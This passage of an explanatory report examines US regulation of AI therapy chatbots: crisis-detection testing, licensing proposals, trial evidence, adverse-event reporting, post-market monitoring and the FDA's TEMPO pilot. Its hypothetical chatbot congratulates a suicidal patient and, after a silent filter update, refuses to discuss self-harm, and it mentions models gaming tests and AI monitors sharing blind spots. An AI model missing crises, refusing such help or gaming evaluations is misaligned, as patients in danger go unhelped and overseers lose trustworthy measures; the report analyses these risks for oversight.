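Most clinicians would probably prefer the cautious detector, but the F1 score counts a missed suicide threat and a false alarm equally, so a company should report the two errors separately. Limbic also checks the chatbot's draft replies and has clinicians supervise patients, so its detector's score does not measure how often the whole service would miss a crisis.

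False alarms add up over a course of treatment. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, a patient who sends 30 messages a day will set it off about once every three days. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. A clinician who has dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss a real alert.

Many crises also develop gradually. According to Innolitics, the FDA would look at how long a device takes to escalate and whether it reassures people too readily. A tester could write a conversation in which the user first complains of poor sleep, later mentions giving away their dog, and finally thanks the chatbot for everything, with no single message threatening suicide. The tester would record when the chatbot first asked directly about suicide, then repeat the conversation with different wording. A matching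 set of harmless conversations, including one in which the user says a deadline is "killing me", would show how often the chatbot overreacts.

A test should grade how the chatbot responds to a possible crisis as well as whether it detects one. Asking a direct question does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but sending the police to someone's home can be frightening. A good test would count an emergency call as an error when asking a question or giving a crisis number would have been enough.

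Benchmarking is especially useful here because crises are rare in trials. Suppose ten participants have a suicidal crisis during a study and the chatbot recognizes all ten. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a company would need about 300 crises without a miss. It could write or collect that many examples for a benchmark. It could also run the detector on old messages from real patients, since a detector only has to classify a message, not continue the conversation. A prospective study would then have to show that patients got help in time.

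Nobody has settled what share of suicidal users a chatbot could acceptably miss. One option is to compare it with clinicians. For outputs with no single correct version, the FDA suggests using the consensus of a clinician panel or the performance of a typical clinician as the benchmark. A typical clinician also misses some suicidal patients, so a chatbot could meet that benchmark and still miss many. It might also reach far more people than any clinician does, and it would make the same kinds of errors everywhere.

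### Proposals to license AI

Some academics want to go further and license clinical AI as states license doctors. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three papers on the subject: one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*; a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*; and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Lenz says the model the agency has adapted consists of medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

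Under this approach, a therapy chatbot would have to pass an exam, treat a limited number of patients under supervision, and then gain more independence if the results were good. It would face new tests at intervals, and patients could look up its record. This suits a product that changes often better than a single review before sale. Regulators would also have an option between full approval and a ban, because they could restrict a chatbot to treating mild depression, just as a professional license restricts what its holder may do.

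Arean made a related suggestion to the committee, based on how institutions credential clinicians. Reviewers would assess the team that developed a chatbot and read transcripts of real or simulated sessions. Professional organizations might issue the licenses, which could bring in expertise the FDA lacks. However, these organizations would not be neutral, because their members compete with chatbots for patients.

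The main objection is that an exam may predict less about a language model than about a person. A person who passes a licensing exam has also spent years with patients, and usually has ordinary abilities that nobody thinks to test. A language model can pass with a very different mix of strengths. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that models have outscored physicians on licensing exams but still answer impossible questions with great confidence. He cited research suggesting that their answers often reflect test-taking skill rather than true reasoning. The FDA's ten elements would help, since several of them test behavior over long conversations, but a company could train its model for those tests too.

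Another difficulty is deciding who is responsible when a chatbot harms someone. A licensed therapist can lose their license and livelihood, but a chatbot faces no such penalty and its maker can release a new version. Digital Health Insights found it unclear how a comparison with the average clinician would fit with legal liability for harm. Abrams worried that companies would use the FDA's authorization of an autonomous chatbot to defend themselves against claims by injured patients. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. A licensing law could make developers bear that responsibility and carry insurance, but an exam alone would not.

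### What the trials have found

Most of the older evidence comes from scripted chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term improvement in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomized trial, college students who used Woebot for two weeks improved moderately more on the PHQ-9 than students who received only information. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a later meta-analysis, notes that most chatbots in earlier reviews retrieved prepared answers. Those results suggest that the exercises may help, but they cannot show that a model writing its own replies would be safe.

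The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, which Jacobson's team built at Dartmouth. The team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective. It then had experts write training conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy. Dartmouth funded the trial, which Heinz and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list.

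Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups. Among people with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The difference is large enough to matter to patients, but some of it may come from getting attention and expecting to improve, which a waiting list does not control for.

Human oversight may also have made the trial safer than ordinary use. Jacobson told the committee that his team monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. A company that sold the same software without this human backup could not rely on the trial's safety record. At the same meeting, Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. One four-week trial against a waiting list, run by the chatbot's developers, does not refute her, but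 it does justify a longer trial with a stronger comparison.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), a Limbic study published in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether AI could conduct a competent session of cognitive behavioral therapy. The researchers assigned 227 people to one session with a licensed therapist, a general language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system, which screens messages, plans the session and checks each reply. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts on a scale that experts use to assess human therapists, without knowing which of the three had conducted each session.

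The models inside Limbic's system scored 4.5 on average, compared with 3.2 for the general models alone, and also outscored the human therapists. About 74 percent of the system's sessions scored above a level that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. Results were similar with all four foundation models the team tried, which suggests that a company might be able to replace the model without losing quality.

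These ratings measure the quality of sessions, and a therapist can follow the method well without the patient getting better. The comparison included only six human therapists, who worked entirely by text, according to Emora Health. Most therapists don't work by typing to a stranger for one session, and the top tenth of the six therapists' sessions could come largely from one person. The participants had concerns such as low mood and worry, and none reported being at risk of harming themselves, so the study provides almost no evidence about crises. Limbic's Medicare patients talk to its agent by telephone, which raises problems, such as misheard words, that a text study could not detect.

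Limbic also analyzed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used its app outside the trial. Among those with the most exposure to its clinical system, 52 percent recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with less. Nobody assigned people to an exposure level, so the ones who completed structured sessions may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with. Some of them also had a human therapist.

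Limbic has a clear interest in the result. It is venture-funded, and its announcement names Khosla Ventures among its backers. The newsletter Therapist Brief noted that the study's lead affiliations are with Limbic and argued that this makes independent replication more important. Blinding the raters protected against some bias, but the company chose the therapists, the format and the kind of participant.

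Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark found a smaller difference between AI and human therapists. In Lamm's *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, 54 clinicians rated AI and human replies to five fictitious patient messages almost equally for overall quality, at 4.00 and 3.96 out of 5. The AI replies scored higher for empathy, but some raters found them generic, too empathetic or not challenging enough. Relying on such ratings is risky because a depressed patient who avoids other people may need a challenge more than sympathy. The raters correctly identified 79 percent of the human replies and 63 percent of the AI ones, so the blinding was only partly successful.

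The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* reports that human therapists outperformed ChatGPT-3.5 at setting an agenda, asking for feedback and applying therapeutic techniques. That model is long out of date, as are the GPT-4 and Llama 3 models in Limbic's study, so neither result reliably shows what current models can do.

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a more recent trial that compared symptoms in university students with psychological distress who used a conversational AI platform or attended group therapy in person. After 12 weeks, the AI group had lower anxiety scores. Group therapy is a much stricter comparison than a waiting list, and the trial lasted three times as long as the treatment period in the Therabot study. But the students knew which treatment they were getting, and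 many distressed university students have problems milder than major depression.

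## How would failures be found after a chatbot is on the market?

A trial may follow a few hundred people for a few weeks, so some of a therapy chatbot's failures will appear only after thousands of patients start using it. If the chatbot is a medical device, its maker must already report serious harm, evaluate complaints and tell the FDA about certain fixes. These duties mostly begin when someone at the company learns of a problem. The FDA is considering more active monitoring but so far has mainly asked questions about it.

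### What makers must report now

A medical device report is a notice to the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction that may be linked to a device. Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must file these reports. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists the main deadlines.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
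| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| User facility | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A manufacturer has 30 days to report an event after learning of it "from any source", according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An email from a patient's sister or a news story would count. The company must also investigate each event, evaluate its cause and explain any information missing from its report.

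Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the threshold for reporting is low because a device counts as contributing to an injury if it was, or may have been, a factor. This includes injuries resulting from poor design, bad labeling or user error. Filing a report is not an admission of fault. However, an injury is serious only if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Three weeks of worsening despair might therefore not qualify, though a suicide attempt often would.

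Companies must also keep complaints on file and check whether each one describes a reportable event. The FDA counts as a complaint any written, electronic or spoken communication that alleges a problem with a device's safety, effectiveness or quality after its release. A patient might therefore make a complaint in the chat itself by typing that last night's advice made everything worse. A company that sends only support emails to its complaints team would not evaluate that message.

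Complaint handling is part of a company's quality system. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026) explains that the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for such systems, since February 2, 2026. Even companies exempt from the manufacturing rules must keep complaint files, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*.

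A company that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health must also tell the FDA in writing, under the eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. It has 10 working days from the start of the correction, according to the copy of the rule on FindLaw. This matters for chatbots because a developer can rewrite their hidden instructions in minutes without any patient noticing. If the developer did so because the chatbot was mishandling suicidal users, it should still tell the FDA. Companies usually conduct recalls voluntarily, but the agency can order one in rare cases, according to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*.

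None of these duties apply to a wellness app or general assistant that is not a medical device.

### How a missed crisis could go unreported

One night, a patient writes to Marlow, the imaginary depression chatbot from the sample label, that she has put her papers in order so that her sister won't have to. Marlow congratulates her on being organized. The next day she attempts suicide and survives.

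Marlow's maker has the conversation on its servers but does not know about the attempt. It sees only that she has stopped logging in, as many users do when they lose interest. Under the regulation, a company becomes aware of an event when an employee has information that reasonably suggests it happened. If nobody at the company reads the transcript or hears from the family, the 30-day reporting period probably never starts. Several other people could report the case, but most of them are not required to.

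| Who may learn of the attempt | Must they report it? | How the case can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The patient and her sister | No | They may not connect it with Marlow, or know that the FDA accepts reports from the public |
| Her psychiatrist, in a private office | No | A clinician's office is not a user facility |
| A hospital that treats her | Yes, if its medical staff learn that Marlow may have contributed | Nobody asks her about apps |
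| Marlow's maker | Yes, if an employee learns of it | Nobody tells the company, or a reviewer attributes the attempt to her depression |

The hospital is the most likely to file a report, but only if the patient goes to one and someone there asks whether she used a chatbot. Emergency staff will ask about medication but may not think to ask about software. The FDA encourages patients, caregivers and clinicians to report voluntarily, and it accepts reports of treatment failures as well as injuries.

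Suppose her sister does write to the company. Depression can lead to suicide without any chatbot, so nearly every such case has another possible explanation. A company need not report a case if its information would lead a medically qualified person to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute. The Code of Federal Regulations counts physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as qualified, and the company must keep the information that person used. Anyone who read this transcript would struggle to conclude that Marlow did not contribute, but a reviewer who hadn't seen it might easily blame the illness.

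Near misses are harder still. If the sister had phoned that night and the patient had come to no harm, there would be no injury to report. The company would have to report the conversation only if it showed a malfunction that could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications, which include the claims on its label, or fails to work as intended. A maker that had specified a 99 percent detection rate might argue that one miss in a hundred met the specification, and Marlow's label warns that it may not notice danger. The argument is weak, since a therapy chatbot is plainly meant to respond to someone in danger. But the definition is easier to apply to a pump that has stopped than to software that is expected to make some errors.

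### What the FDA's database can show

The reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA removes trade secrets and personal information before releasing a report.

Reports alone cannot give a failure rate, because nobody has to report the conversations that went well. If one chatbot has ten reports and another has two, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have more users or a more diligent safety team.

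Failures caused by AI are especially hard to identify. A hospital can describe a harmful reply without knowing whether a language model or a fixed script produced it. The FDA groups devices under product codes that reflect their intended use and risk. If a generative chatbot shared a code with scripted therapy apps, a search by code would return both. A search for "language model" might miss UpDoc, the insulin app, because its public FDA documents do not use the term. Some manufacturers may also send quarterly summaries instead of individual reports, and a summary could leave out the chatbot's harmful wording. A search that found no reports would therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot was safe.

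The eCFR defines postmarket surveillance as the "active, systematic, scientifically valid" collection and analysis of data about a marketed device. The FDA could make this surveillance a special control for the first generative therapy chatbot, and would then have to decide what the company should look for and how.

### The monitoring that the FDA is considering

According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes three parts of a monitoring program. The company would repeat its benchmark tests against thresholds set in advance, clinicians would review samples of real conversations, and the company would watch for drift, meaning a change in performance as users, inputs or the underlying model change. The agency also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work. Hall Render notes that the FDA recognizes these supervisors would need evaluation too.

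The November 2025 advisory committee was more specific about therapy. According to the FDA, the committee thought monitoring after release should match the evidence collected beforehand and track trends in engagement, adherence and symptoms. If Marlow's trial used the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, its maker would keep collecting PHQ-9 scores. The committee also wanted companies to plan how information about a patient's use would reach the prescriber. That might have helped Marlow's patient, because her psychiatrist could have seen that she had suddenly stopped using the chatbot and called her.

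#### Reading a sample of conversations

Missed crises are too rare for review by clinicians to find many of them. Suppose Marlow recognized all 300 crises in its benchmark before going on sale. Its true miss rate could still be nearly 1 percent, since a chatbot that misses 1 percent of crises has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of recognizing all 300.

Suppose patients have a million conversations with Marlow each month and one in 1,000 involves a suicidal crisis. Marlow could miss up to about ten of those 1,000 crises. If clinicians read 2,000 conversations chosen at random, they have only a 2 percent chance of seeing any of those ten. The sample would contain about two crises on average, and Marlow would probably have handled both well.

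A clinician who spent five minutes on each conversation would need about a month of full-time work to read 2,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten misses, clinicians would have to read about 259,000 conversations, which would take about 130 people a month.

Random review is much better at finding common faults. If Marlow gave advice about medication in 1 percent of conversations, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 examples. The sample could also show whether a treatment for depression was slowly turning into a companion. The committee wanted companies to avoid this kind of shift away from the intended use. However, random review means that strangers read intimate conversations, which raises privacy questions.

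#### Letting software read everything

A detector can scan all one million conversations. Suppose it flags 95 percent of the crises (its sensitivity) and clears 98 percent of the other conversations (its specificity).

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector would raise 21 false alarms for every real crisis it found. Reading every flagged conversation would take ten or eleven clinicians, which is expensive but far more efficient than random review. A specificity of 99.9 percent would reduce the false alarms to 999, about one for each real crisis, but a stricter detector would probably also miss more crises.

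These figures may overstate how well the detector would do on the cases that matter most. The review is meant to find crises that Marlow missed, and the detector may miss the same ones. If the two programs made unrelated errors, the detector would flag nine or ten of Marlow's ten misses. But if both ran on the same foundation model, and that model classified putting one's papers in order as routine organizing, the detector might flag only a few. Building the detector on a different model should help, though models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes.

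Someone also has to check the detector. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that human experts audit an AI grader against acceptance rates above 95 percent while a second AI model checked the first. That standard would be nearly useless for rare events if the company measured it across all conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a crisis, a grader that marked every conversation safe would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The auditors would need to score crises separately, but there are few among the conversations that the detector clears. A random sample of 2,000 cleared conversations would have only a 10 percent chance of including any of the 50 crises that the detector overlooked. The company would therefore also need information from outside the chat, such as symptom scores, emergency visits and calls to patients who suddenly stop using the chatbot.

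#### Watching for drift

Detecting drift means looking for changes in both inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Marlow's inputs might change if the company attracted younger patients who wrote in unfamiliar slang. The company could check for changes in outputs by tracking how often Marlow offers a crisis number.

Suppose Marlow normally does so in 1 percent of conversations, or about 333 times a day. If the share fell to 0.8 percent after an update, the daily count would drop to about 267. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and the company could notice it within a day. Someone would still have to read the conversations to find out whether Marlow had begun to ignore people in danger or had stopped bothering people who were safe.

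According to the FDA, its advisers recommended in 2024 automated tools to track drift, hallucinations and adverse events, and ways to share the results with clinicians and patients. A psychiatrist could use those results when deciding whether to keep prescribing Marlow.

#### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter. The American Hospital Association told the agency, in comments described by the trade magazine 24x7, that monitoring "should not be overly burdensome and resource-intensive". In any case, hospitals could do little to monitor a chatbot that patients use at home, because its maker holds the conversations.

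The maker also has the most to lose from finding a problem. Each missed crisis it discovers may require a report to the FDA and could later become evidence in a lawsuit, and it will usually discover fewer if it checks less carefully. The FDA's idea of having independent clinicians review the samples would reduce this conflict of interest, provided the company did not choose which conversations they saw.

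### Planned changes and surprise updates

A chatbot can change because its maker modifies it on purpose, because its model gradually evolves, or because the foundation model's developer updates the model. If Marlow's maker wanted to add Spanish, a predetermined change control plan would work roughly as follows:

1. The company describes the change and its limits. Marlow will offer the same therapy to the same kind of patient, in Spanish.
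2. It sets the tests and pass marks. For example, Spanish-speaking clinicians might grade sample sessions, and Marlow might have to pass a crisis benchmark written in Spanish.
3. After the FDA authorizes the plan, the company builds the Spanish version and runs the tests.
4. If the new version passes, the company can release it. If it fails, the plan does not permit its release.

Innolitics told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that such a plan was like "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". Crowell & Moring advises companies to start planning while they design the device, because the plan goes into the marketing submission. A company can also add a plan later, as Cognoa did with its autism software, but that requires another submission.

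For software that adapts on its own, the FDA would look at how specifically the plan describes each change, what limits apply to automatic updates and how the company will track performance afterward. It would also check whether the company tells users in the labeling when an automatic change takes effect.

A switch to a new foundation model might fit into a plan if Marlow's maker controlled the timing. The model's developer would have to keep the old version available while the maker ran the full benchmark on the new one. The maker would switch only if the new version matched the results from before Marlow went on sale. Without repeating the clinical trial, though, nobody would know for certain that patients still improved as much.

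#### When the developer gives no warning

The foundation model's developer could also change the model or its filters without telling anyone. Hall Render points out that foundation models can affect when a product refuses a request and what content it allows. Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks discussion of self-harm. Marlow used to ask patients who raised the subject whether they were safe, but now it replies that it cannot help with that topic, even though Marlow's maker has not changed the software.

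The change control plan would not prevent this, because patients would be using the new version before the maker had tested it. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering approaches that range from documenting a change in the company's quality system to getting the agency's authorization before making it. The maker could not get advance authorization for a change that had already happened.

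Testing the chatbot every night is one way to detect such an update. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether nightly tests would be enough to detect an unexpected change to a cloud company's model. How well they would work depends on the size of the change. Suppose Marlow's maker runs 300 test crises each night and investigates whenever Marlow misses eight or more.

| Marlow's true miss rate | Average misses per night | Chance of an investigation that night |
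|---|---|---|
| 1% (before the update) | 3 | About 1% |
| 2% | 6 | About 25% |
| 5% | 15 | About 98% |

If Marlow's miss rate did not change, the maker would have a false alarm about once every three months. It would almost certainly notice a jump to 5 percent on the first night. A rise to 2 percent would double the number of patients whose crises Marlow missed, but the test might not detect it for several nights. The maker could add more cases, but it would need to keep some of them secret from its engineers, who might otherwise gradually adjust Marlow to pass the test without making it safer for patients.

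Monitoring also detects a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. With 1,000 crises a month, about 33 patients a day would have one while talking to Marlow, so even a perfect nightly test could come too late for some of them.

The maker would then need a way to respond. It could return to the previous model, if the developer still offered it, or replace open conversation with fixed exercises and crisis contacts. It could also suspend Marlow entirely, but patients in the middle of treatment might feel abandoned. The maker would do better to decide with clinicians before an emergency than to leave the decision to the engineer on duty. If it corrected Marlow to reduce a risk to health, the 10-day reporting rule would apply.

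A chatbot maker could prevent surprise updates by running a fixed copy of the model on its own servers, but the chatbot's performance could still drift as patients and their language change. The maker would also have to find and fix the old model's faults itself.

### Should monitoring replace some of the evidence from before the sale?

Innolitics thinks the most important idea in the August 2026 paper is that the FDA might accept monitoring after launch in place of evidence gathered before it. It argues that a study done months before launch tests one version of a device on one group of people, and can bankrupt a company with no revenue yet. Monitoring continues after launch and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics designs tests and prepares submissions for such companies, so it has a commercial interest in what the FDA decides.

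According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025), the FDA noted that year that companies test many AI devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The problem is serious for therapy chatbots, whose foundation models may change before a long trial ends.

But monitoring is a poor way to find out whether a therapy works, because it has no comparison group. If the average PHQ-9 score of Marlow's patients fell by 5 points in 12 weeks, nobody could tell how much of the drop Marlow caused. The company could run a randomized trial after Marlow went on the market, but it would have less reason to finish a trial that might end its business. In the meantime, some patients would use Marlow instead of a treatment with better evidence.

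Lenz points out that existing guidance would already let the agency authorize some devices with open questions about their effectiveness if data collected later could answer them. The device center has been reluctant to do this in the past, which seems right for a depression treatment, because effectiveness is the hardest question to answer through monitoring.

Relying on monitoring to establish safety involves a trade-off between speed and patient risk. The FDA's 2024 advisers suggested interim deployment phases, in which a company would presumably release its device to a limited group first. This would expose fewer people to an unknown fault, but the fault would take longer to find. At 10,000 conversations a month, about ten of Marlow's conversations would involve a crisis, so reaching 300 crises would take two and a half years. A wider release would produce the information sooner but put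 more patients at risk. A benchmark can supply 300 simulated crises before anyone is in danger, and it costs far less than a trial, so there is little reason to let a company postpone that test.

Other questions could reasonably wait until the chatbot is on the market. A trial of a few hundred people cannot show how well Marlow works for every age group and dialect, or whether some patients become dependent on it after a year. A company could launch with solid evidence of benefit in its main group of patients and study these questions as use grows.

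For such an arrangement to work, the FDA would have to specify how many conversations independent clinicians will review, when the results are due, and what miss rate would require the company to stop enrolling patients. It would also need the power to enforce those terms, which it may not have under current law.

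## Why are some AI therapy products treating patients before authorization?

In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which lets selected companies treat certain Medicare patients with unauthorized devices while collecting data for a later marketing submission. By late August 2026, the agency had chosen four companies, including Limbic, which uses an AI voice to deliver therapy by telephone, and SonderMind, which offers a smartphone app.

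### What the FDA may waive, and what it asks for

Ordinarily, a company can give patients an unauthorized device only in a clinical study, and it may not promote or commercialize the device. Each participant must give informed consent, and an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects people in research, must approve the study. A company in the pilot can ask the agency not to enforce any of these requirements, according to the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025). The agency then decides for each device which requirements to waive and on what conditions, such as cautions in the labeling.

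Waiving ethics review could make a large difference because an ethics board is normally the main independent check on studies of the kind of device allowed in the pilot. The pilot excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, and studies of lower-risk devices generally need the board's approval but not the FDA's. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) lists premarket authorization and the investigational device rules as examples of requirements the agency intends to waive, so it is unclear whether the agency also waived ethics review and research consent for a particular company.

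To qualify for the pilot, a product must meet the legal definition of a device, so a wellness app or general assistant that falls outside it cannot take part. The product must also be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient care. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a page of answers for companies, explains that the device should be finished or nearly finished and that its maker must be based in the United States. A US legal entity with a tax number and device records at a registered US site meets the location requirement, which may explain how Limbic, which has its roots in London, could join.

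In return, the FDA asks companies for:

- data showing that the device is adequately safe, and a reasonable expectation that it could benefit patients
- a plan to reduce risks and to collect and report data on how the device performs
- performance goals and a statistical plan for judging patients' outcomes
- interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress
- a timeline for a marketing submission

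A reasonable expectation of benefit is a much lower standard than the reasonable assurance of effectiveness that a De Novo classification requires. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence a company needs to enter the pilot, or what counts as a serious risk. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* found no limit on how long a device may stay in the pilot, no process for removing one, and no stated consequence if the data are inconclusive or negative.

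The FDA plans to accept up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care, one of which is depression and anxiety. Its notice sets no limit on how many patients each company may treat.

### How Medicare pays for the treatment

Companies can use the waivers only within ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year test of a new way to pay for chronic care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the test, which began in July 2026 and covers people in Original Medicare, the government-run form of the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and older. In September, CMS extended ACCESS to more chronic conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

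Organizations that join must enroll as Medicare providers and appoint a clinical director, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS, FDA Launch Pilot Programs to Modernize Digital Health for Medicare*. A device maker can join directly or supply its product to an organization that has joined.

Mondaq reports that the payment for treating depression or anxiety is $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in the follow-on period, and that the patient owes a fifth of it. CMS withholds half of the payment until the end of the year. According to a second Mondaq article, the organization can recover the full withheld amount if at least half of its patients reach the outcome target.

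These payments reward improvement, whatever caused it. Suppose 50 of 100 patients reach the target, but 40 of them would have done so without treatment. The organization would earn the full amount, although its treatment helped only 10 patients reach the target.

### Limbic's Unpacked and SonderMind's app

| | Unpacked | SonderMind Adjunctive Care Application |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Cognitive behavioral therapy in 20-minute telephone sessions with an AI voice | Smartphone app used alongside therapy or medication |
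| Who may use it | Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety who speak English and have a telephone | Adults aged 22 and older with moderate depression or anxiety |
| Exclusions | Include suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia, eating disorders, and frailty in people over 80 | Suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis and post-traumatic stress disorder |
| Generative AI | Yes | Unclear |

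Limbic began offering Unpacked on August 27, 2026. According to Innolitics, it appears to be the first generative AI device doing substantial clinical work on the US market with the FDA's knowledge. Patients can use a landline and need no internet connection. They have scheduled sessions and can also call to check in at any hour.

Limbic set up its own medical group to provide the care, and it waives patients' share of the cost, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documentation.

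Licensed clinicians review patients' progress and session content, receive real-time safety alerts, and can change or take over treatment. If a patient is at immediate risk, the clinician follows an emergency protocol, according to a Limbic press release carried by City AM (2026).

SonderMind has published much less about its product. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* names only Limbic and Cadence, which makes a blood pressure tool, as using generative AI. That list may be incomplete, because Innolitics says Dexcom, the glucose monitor company that is the fourth participant, also uses generative AI. SonderMind (2025) has promoted generative AI features for therapists, including session notes and treatment plans, but these do not establish what its patient app uses, and the app could be entirely scripted.

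As of early December 2026, the FDA did not appear to have named any more participants, and neither mental health company appeared to have published results from the pilot. Unpacked had been available for only about three months, which left little time to measure whether patients stayed well.

### The case for treating patients now

Supporters of the pilot point first to the shortage of care. Limbic says 73 percent of providers in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, cannot accept new patients, mostly because their caseloads are full. A 2025 KevinMD opinion article argues that many older adults must choose between an AI tool "and nothing", and that office-based care does not reach people who cannot leave home.

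That argument is stronger for Unpacked than for SonderMind's app, whose users are supposed to be in therapy or on medication already. It still has limits, because frail people over 80, many of whom struggle to leave home, cannot use Unpacked.

Supporters also say the usual route to market suits software poorly. An interviewee in Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) said that FDA clearance discourages software companies, and called TEMPO a potential "middle ground" between clearance and selling directly through app stores. Woebot's history supports the claim about clearance. TEMPO is also safer than the app store in some ways. Patients in the pilot have a responsible clinician and the company has agreed to report problems to the FDA, while someone who asks a general assistant for therapy has neither protection.

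The other main appeal of the pilot is real-world data. When the FDA announced the first participant, Michelle Tarver, the director of its device center, said the pilot would help generate the evidence needed to ensure that these technologies "truly deliver" for patients (FDA, 2026). Trials often leave out older people with several illnesses, and Medicare covers many of them. A company that treats them by telephone for a year could find misheard words, abandoned treatment and relapses that a short trial might miss.

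### The case against

The FDA has not evaluated whether either product works for its use in the pilot. TEMPO lets a newer and less predictable technology reach patients on weaker evidence than the agency requires for scripted therapy apps. The best published study of Limbic's system, for example, covered only single typed sessions. Another Limbic study, mentioned in Fierce Healthcare, found that patients bonded more strongly with the agent by voice than by text. A stronger bond may help therapy, but it doesn't show that symptoms improve.

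Data from the pilot may not settle the question either. Limbic makes the device, provides the care, measures the outcomes and earns more if the outcomes are good. Its patients' scores come from questionnaires, and patients who like the voice on the telephone may report feeling better to please it. SonderMind has a further problem, since its users may improve because of their antidepressants or their therapist.

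Unlike most monitoring, ACCESS has a control group. CMS randomly assigns some of the people who try to enroll to this group. They keep their other Medicare benefits but cannot join ACCESS with any provider for 12 months. CMS could use Medicare records to compare the two groups' hospital stays and spending, but it may not have depression scores for people whom no ACCESS provider is treating. CMS also describes the control group as a way to evaluate the payment model, which covers many products. Even a separate comparison for Unpacked would only show whether it was better than usual care, and some of the benefit might come from regular attention.

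Limbic could answer the question more directly by randomly assigning some patients to Unpacked and others to regular phone calls from someone who offers support but not therapy. Every patient would get some help, so the shortage of therapists is not a good reason to avoid such a trial. The FDA could make the trial a condition of staying in the pilot.

#### Who sets the goals and exclusions

Companies propose whom their device is for, what results it should achieve and how to analyze those results. The FDA can object, and the exclusions a company proposes may be sensible. However, the agency's public list of participants gives each device's intended use and contraindications but not its performance goals, so outsiders cannot check whether a company set an easy target or changed it after seeing the results.

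Exclusions also protect patients only if someone applies them correctly. A patient's records may show a dementia diagnosis, but early dementia often goes undiagnosed and could be hard to notice in a 20-minute call about low mood. Limbic excludes people who have suicidal thoughts at the start, but such thoughts can begin in the fifth week of treatment, so Unpacked still has to recognize them.

#### How much can a clinician supervise?

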